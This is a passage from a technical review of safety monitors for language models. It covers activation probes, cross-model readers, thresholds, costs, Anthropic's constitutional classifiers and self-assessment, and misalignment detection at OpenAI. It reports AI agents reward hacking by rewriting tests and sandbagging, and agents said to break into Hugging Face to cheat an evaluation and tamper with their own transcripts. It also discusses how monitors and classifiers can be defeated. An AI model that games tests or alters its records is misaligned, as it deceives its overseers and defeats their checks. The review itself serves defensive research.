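On collections it wasn't trained on, TACIT's best lead over AgentDoG shrinks from 23.9 points to 4.6, and its linear probe on Llama falls behind AgentDoG. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, the multi-layer version on Qwen drops from 86.5 to 48.3, about what guessing would give on balanced data. So the activations contain information about unsafe tool use, but a probe trained on other collections doesn't detect it.

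The study also includes the comparison missing from the SIREN paper, fine-tuning the whole reading model on the same data. The linear probes scored 3.5 and 4.2 points below the fine-tuned models, while the multi-layer version scored 2 points higher than fine-tuning on Qwen and about the same on Llama. Most of TACIT's large lead over the released guards therefore comes from its training data. The main advantage of reading activations is that it gives a similar result with far less training.

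TACIT is a true cross-model monitor because it has no access to the agent's activations. One of the six collections, OpenAgentSafety, contains trajectories from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The linear probes scored about 68 on it, and the best guard scored 43. When that collection was held out of training, the Qwen probe scored 56 and the Llama probe 48, compared with 49 for AgentDoG. Since TACIT scores complete trajectories, the results do not show whether it could stop an agent before a damaging action.

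### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or test a model without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. A coding agent might change a failing test so that it passes instead of fixing the program. Each edit can look like ordinary work, so a monitor has to recognise that the agent is cheating.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested whether a model's activations reveal reward hacking while it writes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on ordinary instructions, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples. Their monitor applies sparse autoencoders to the last four layers, scores every token with a logistic classifier, and averages the scores over tokens and layers. They trained it only on the purely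 ordinary and purely hacking versions, not on any of the mixtures.

The researchers compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. On the mixtures, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning but rose towards the end in Qwen's, so a streaming monitor that stops checking early could work on Llama and fail on Qwen.

These scores are hard to interpret because the training labels recorded which version of the model produced an activation, not whether a particular answer cheated, so the monitor may partly recognise the effects of fine-tuning. If a version cheated in 77 percent of its answers, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.87. GPT-4o judged the answers from their text alone, so agreement with it can't show that activations reveal cheating that a reader would miss.

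*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this caution. It tested such models in a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. For Qwen, the activation score alone predicted bad next actions with an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation raised this to 0.667. The activation score was better at predicting explicit cheating, with an AUROC of 0.769. The version trained on half hacking examples cheated most, in 45 percent of cases by the study's measure, but the version trained only on hacking examples had the highest activation scores. A high score seems to indicate a general tendency to cheat more than an imminent bad action.

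Goodfire studied much larger models in September 2026 and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks. These figures cover more than tampering with a test, since Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. The signal is a mean-difference direction derived from simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One was a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in real use.

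That is good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure. It also suggests a source of false alarms, because an agent legitimately looking for loopholes in a test would process similar ideas. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells monitors, so a test by an outside group would make them more convincing.

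Text alone can reveal a lot of reward hacking. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested prompted judges on MALT, a dataset of agent runs. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Making the agents' reasoning vaguer or shorter changed the results little. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a much smaller experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a planted bug in the answer checker. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, because the model learned only obvious tricks.

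### Would another reader detect it?

The March study and Goodfire's both used the acting model's own activations, and neither tested a different model as the reader. A monitor can keep working after some changes to the acting model. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without examples of that model cheating. After further training had made cheating more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it. But both versions came from the same model, so this is only weak evidence about whether an unrelated model could serve as the reader.

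How well an unrelated reader works probably depends on what the transcript contains. If an agent opens an answer key or rewrites a test, another model can detect this from the transcript, and METR's results suggest that transcripts often contain such evidence. The reader's probe would need labels for the behaviour itself. If the March monitor partly recognised traces of fine-tuning, an unrelated reader would lose that part of the signal because it has not had the same fine-tuning. A solution copied from memory would also be hard to detect unless the agent mentioned it or the reader had memorised the solution too.

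A cross-model monitor also depends on an accurate transcript. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A monitor that reads an altered transcript will miss whatever the agent removed, so the operator needs to record the agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot change them.

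## Thresholds, running costs and the monitor's place among other checks

When a text scores above the monitor's threshold, the operator can block the reply, pass it to another checker, or log it for later review. The right choice depends largely on what share of flagged texts are harmful, which may be small because harmful exchanges are rare in ordinary use.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor catches 80 percent of the harmful exchanges and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A stronger model then reviews everything the monitor flags, keeping 90 percent of the true flags and 2 percent of the false ones.

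| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the monitor | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| After the second review | 720 | 200 | 78% |

Blocking everything the monitor flags would interrupt about twelve harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If people checked the flags instead, at five minutes each, the work would take about 900 hours. Adding the second review before the human check would cut that to 77 hours, but it would also dismiss 80 harmful exchanges that the monitor had flagged, lowering recall from 80 to 72 percent.

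The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of harmful exchanges divided by the number of harmless ones. Each check multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × recall / false-positive rate

The odds start at 1 to 999. The monitor multiplies them by 0.80/0.01 = 80, which gives 0.08, and the second review multiplies them by 0.90/0.02 = 45, which gives 3.6. Cutting the monitor's false-positive rate to a tenth would make its flags more reliable than catching every harmful exchange would. If the monitor caught every harmful exchange at the same false-positive rate, 9 percent of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80 percent but had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 44 percent would be right.

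The 78 percent figure assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to misjudge the harmless exchanges that fooled the monitor than other harmless exchanges. That assumption may well be wrong. If both react to the same alarming vocabulary, both will probably flag a nurse's question about a fatal dose. If the second reviewer kept 20 percent of the false flags instead of 2 percent, only 26 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

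The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, reports probes that classify an agent's next tool call as risky or not with 90.3 percent accuracy on gpt-oss-20b. If one call in 100 were risky and the probe were equally accurate on risky and non-risky calls, about 9 percent of the calls it flagged would be risky.

### Setting the threshold on live traffic

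A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but an operator should not treat it as the probability that a text is harmful, because researchers often train probes on data that is half harmful. In such data, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a text is harmful are 99 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 99 to 999, a probability of 9 percent. Even the 9 percent figure assumes that the probe's scores were accurate probabilities on the training data and that live texts resemble that data.

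A more reliable method is to calibrate the threshold on ordinary traffic. The operator scores a sample of harmless exchanges and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of them scores above it. A lower share requires a larger sample. With 10,000 exchanges and a target of 0.1 percent, only ten scores lie above the threshold, and because of sampling error the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.18 percent. With 100,000 exchanges, the range narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12 percent.

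Operators rarely have that many labelled exchanges. They can use unlabelled traffic instead, since nearly all of it is harmless, but the few harmful exchanges can distort a strict threshold. In the example above, a flag rate of 0.1 percent allows 1,000 flags, which is also the number of harmful exchanges. If most of those score high, they take up most of the flags, and the threshold ends up much stricter than intended. People therefore need to check the highest-scoring exchanges before the operator sets the threshold.

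Setting a threshold on a public dataset gives only a rough estimate of the refusal rate on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a series of systems that Anthropic built to stop users of its Claude models from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set two of the earlier systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073 percent and the other 0.038 percent, a difference of almost a factor of two. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so a difference in what users asked may explain part of the gap.

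Calibration on live traffic measures false alarms, but it can't easily measure recall. In the example, the monitor passes almost 990,000 exchanges, of which 200 are harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the passed exchanges would find about two harmful ones, too few to estimate a rate. Recall therefore has to be estimated on test sets, despite their problems with unfamiliar sources.

A monitor with a continuous score also lets the operator vary the threshold over the course of a response. Jiao and colleagues suggest a lenient threshold while a model's reasoning is still repeating the user's sensitive question, and a stricter one as it approaches the final answer. They consider this an advantage over guard models, which output a label. This advantage is limited, because an operator can also use the probability a guard model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score.

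### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

Suppose one monitor catches 90 percent of harmful texts with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and another catches 80 percent with a rate of 1 percent. On a test set that is half harmful, the first has the higher F1, 0.92 compared with 0.88. But on the million exchanges above, fewer than 2 percent of the first monitor's flags would be correct, compared with 7 percent of the second's.

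The second monitor is not necessarily better either, because the first may simply have a lower threshold. The two can be compared fairly by raising the first monitor's threshold until it also flags 1 percent of harmless texts, then measuring the recall of both. Many of the F1 scores in this field come from default thresholds, so a lead of a few points can reflect a different threshold rather than a better monitor.

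Recall at a single very low false-positive rate is noisy because it depends on a handful of harmless test texts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the logarithmic version of AUROC that He and colleagues later used for streaming probes, covering false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent. Rates between 0.1 and 1 percent carry half the weight in this measure, compared with less than 1 percent in an ordinary AUROC.

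### What it costs to run a second model

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. An 8-billion-parameter reading model therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, and a 400-billion-parameter writing model performs about 800 billion. If both process the same tokens once, the reading model adds about 2 percent to the writing model's computation. A reading model with 0.6 billion parameters would add about 0.15 percent.

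The 2 percent applies to a dense writing model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the writing model had 400 billion parameters but used 20 billion per token, the same reader would add 40 percent.

Long conversations can also raise the cost. The writing model normally stores its computation for earlier turns and processes only the new text. A reading model that doesn't do this has to reprocess the whole conversation after every turn. Over ten turns of 500 tokens each, it would process 27,500 tokens instead of 5,000, and its share of the bill would rise from 2 to 11 percent. Storing the reading model's computation avoids this but takes up memory.

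Running a probe on activations that already exist takes far less computation than running a separate model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma-3-27B would need 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The estimate assumes vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Gemma-3-27B's have 5,376. With the correct size, the ratio would still be about 16,000.

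A probe on a single layer uses even less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about a million times less than a language-model monitor, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Llama-3.3-70B has vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer needs about 16,000 operations per token, a millionth of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs.

A cross-model monitor does not get that million-fold reduction in computation. The figure excludes the work of producing the activations, because the writing model has to compute them anyway. A separate reading model computes them only for the monitor, so the operator has to run all 16 billion operations, and the probe's 16,000 or fewer add almost nothing to the total. A cross-model probe therefore needs an amount of computation much closer to that of a guard model of the same size than to that of a probe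 on the writing model.

A developer can still reduce the computation by running the reading model only up to the layer the probe uses. If that is layer 20 of 32, the monitor avoids more than a third of a full pass. The developer can also run many probes on the same pass, since each one adds almost no computation.

A cross-model monitor adds delay as well as computation. A probe on the writing model's activations produces its score while the model writes. A cross-model monitor needs at least one additional forward pass, as Cunningham and colleagues note of standalone output classifiers. This delay does not matter for a review at the end of the day, but it affects users if the service holds back each part of a reply until the monitor has scored it.

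### SIREN's fourfold saving over guard models

Jiao and colleagues report that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN, which reads activations from all layers. They reason that SIREN needs one forward pass, while a guard model must also generate a verdict of at least four tokens. Their example uses a 128-token input.

The formula for the guard's compute counts only the four tokens the guard writes and omits the 128 it must process first. The ratio of about four comes from comparing those four tokens with a SIREN pass counted as one token. If both sides include the input, SIREN processes 128 tokens and the guard about 132, so SIREN saves 3 percent.

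The saving shrinks further as the text gets longer, to 0.4 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.04 percent for 10,000. It would be larger if the guard wrote more than a short label. A guard's instructions, which usually list the kinds of harm, also add tokens, but a service can process these once and reuse the result. The saving in time may be greater than the saving in operations, because a model writes its tokens one after another but can process an input all at once.

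The error also affects the case for combining several readers. Jiao and colleagues write that two SIREN readers together still need much less computation than one guard. When the input is counted, two readers of the guard's size need about twice as much computation as the guard. Their most accurate combination uses three readers totalling almost 6 billion parameters, so it needs more computation than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

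SIREN's savings are clearer in training, because the reading model stays unchanged. Training the classifier for Qwen3-4B took six hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. A developer can therefore update the definition of harm quickly without fine-tuning a whole model.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

Anthropic's earlier safety classifiers were separate language models. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check what users sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to the cost of running the service. Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to get similar accuracy by reusing computation the guarded model already performs.

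The researchers trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. All of the classifiers judged only the prompt, so the results don't directly measure how well they detect harmful replies. Some were ordinary linear probes. For another type, the researchers copied the guarded model's final layer and retrained the copy to complete a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The guarded model runs as usual, and the copy takes the activations of its second-to-last layer as input.

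The classifier with one retrained layer performed about as well as a standalone model that used 25 percent as much compute as the guarded model, while itself using an estimated 4.25 percent. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The two best probes performed better than a standalone model that used 2 percent as much compute as the guarded model and worse than one that used 9 percent. One of these probes, which took the highest value of a moving average of its token scores, used about 0.1 percent. The other, a prompted probe, used about 3 percent because the guarded model also had to process the added question. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest standalone model, which used 0.6 percent. The 4.25 and 0.1 percent figures are illustrations, not measurements, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

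Part of the harmful test set came from people who had attacked other classifiers, so the study can't show how well these classifiers would withstand attacks aimed specifically at them.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a second stage

A cheap first stage can screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. As Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains, the first stage can then afford a higher false-positive rate, because a flag leads to another check and not to a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

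total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. They ignore harmful ones because these are so rare. With a probe that costs 0.1 percent of the guarded model, a second stage as expensive as that model, and f at 5 percent, the total is 5.1 percent. In their tests, such a system reduced the cost of checking by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of accuracy.

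A cross-model monitor can also be the first stage. In the earlier example, the 8-billion-parameter reader uses 2 percent as much compute as the writing model and flags 1.1 percent of exchanges. If a judge as large as the writing model reviews only those, the two stages together use about 3 percent as much compute as the writing model, compared with 100 percent if the judge reviewed every exchange.

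The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on that model's activations scores every exchange while the model replies, and it sends suspicious exchanges to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. The final score combines the two outputs before they become probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

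If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −1, the result is +0.65, so the classifier's doubt weakens the flag without cancelling it.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system's decisions had no effect on users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, which would mean 500 refusals per million exchanges. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a monitor for harm in general would have to flag more.

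Nearly all of the cost comes from the second stage. An earlier version used a separate small language model as its first stage, which cost about a third as much to run as the second stage and escalated about 10 percent of the traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, that version cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With the probe as the first stage, the cost falls to about 0.055, about an eighth as much, which matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

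A cross-model probe would lose most of that saving if its reading model cost as much as the earlier first stage. The total would then be 0.33 + 0.055, or about 0.39, hardly less than before. A reading model that costs a tenth as much as the second stage would reduce the total to about 0.16. A company that can read its own model's activations has little financial reason to use a separate reading model.

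*Constitutional Classifiers++* also has evidence on whether two checks make independent errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe and the Haiku classifier also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers. This supports combining different kinds of monitor. But the probe differed from the classifiers in both method and underlying model, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit a cross-model probe would keep.

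The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. The second stage can correct some of these errors.

The evidence that the final system is harder to get past than the earlier two-stage version is weaker than the evidence on cost. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious weakness, which the paper defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the earlier version. At that rate, they would be expected to find about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the lower count could be due to chance. The results do suggest that replacing the first model with a probe did not make the system much easier to defeat.

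### Asking the model that had the conversation

Anthropic now also uses self-assessment, a method without probes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The user doesn't receive any of this.

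The method takes little computation because the model's work on the conversation is still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a short answer. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the answer takes about ten tokens and the check adds less than 2 percent to the computation. The 8-billion-parameter reader in the earlier example adds about the same.

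At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. The 78 percent excludes any harmful conversation that classifier missed, and if self-assessment flagged one, it would count as a false positive.

Self-assessment works better in larger models. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest at the same false-positive rate. Self-assessment also seems to handle new kinds of harm well. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. This is a serious advantage because probes have often done badly on unfamiliar data, although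 a large model will have learned a lot about fraud before it was trained to write assessments.

Self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent when used to stop attacks immediately, so Anthropic uses it to review conversations after they end. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team.

Grouping flags by user helps with the base-rate problem. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a user with 100 harmless conversations gets one false flag on average. If the errors are independent, only about one such user in 300 gets five or more. A user with 20 harmful conversations among 100 would get about 16 flags. The errors won't be fully independent, though. A security researcher's harmless conversations may all trigger flags for the same reason, so a person still has to review the account.

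Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This shows the value of running a check on all conversations instead of only those an earlier stage has flagged.

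Self-assessment is therefore a strong alternative to probes for detecting misuse by users. It is less suitable for detecting misconduct by the model itself, because the model might not assess itself honestly.

### Which deployed systems read another model

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that looks for misconduct by the company's own models in internal traffic. The system starts with activation probes, called "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a response by people. To evaluate the system, OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has testers try to defeat it.

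According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes inspect the acting model's internal activity at every token it generates. Google's probes for Gemini also read the deployed model. *AI safety at the frontier* notes that Google and Anthropic arrived at the same basic design, in which a probe runs first and a language model checks the suspicious cases.

None of these systems reads one model's activations to flag another's outputs. Anthropic's second-stage classifier is a different model from the one it guards, but it is an ordinary text classifier. Self-assessment reuses the guarded model's stored computation but takes the verdict from what that model writes. The flag rates and savings from deployed systems are therefore evidence about monitors that read the guarded model's own activations. Nobody has published comparable figures from live traffic for a cross-model monitor.

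This is probably because these companies run their own models and can get the activations with almost no extra work. *Rogue AI agents* points out that their customers have to trust the provider with everything inside a closed model. A customer could run a cross-model monitor today, but would have to calibrate it on its own traffic, with little experience from others to draw on.

### Checks in sequence and side by side

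Each added stage makes the remaining flags more reliable but loses some harmful exchanges. If a monitor flags 80 percent of harmful exchanges and three further stages each keep 90 percent of the true flags, only 58 percent of harmful exchanges are still flagged at the end. Later stages can't recover an exchange that the monitor didn't flag, so the monitor's threshold should be fairly low.

Running checks side by side raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and an operator reviews any exchange that either one flags. If their errors are independent, together they catch 96 percent of the harmful exchanges and flag about 2 percent of the harmless ones. An operator could run a probe that needs little compute alongside a text-based monitor, then send all their flags to a stronger reviewer.

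Probes can also become less reliable when someone optimises text or a model against them, which is another reason to use several different checks.

Even a good combination of checks protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors produced some 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers left no record for later review.
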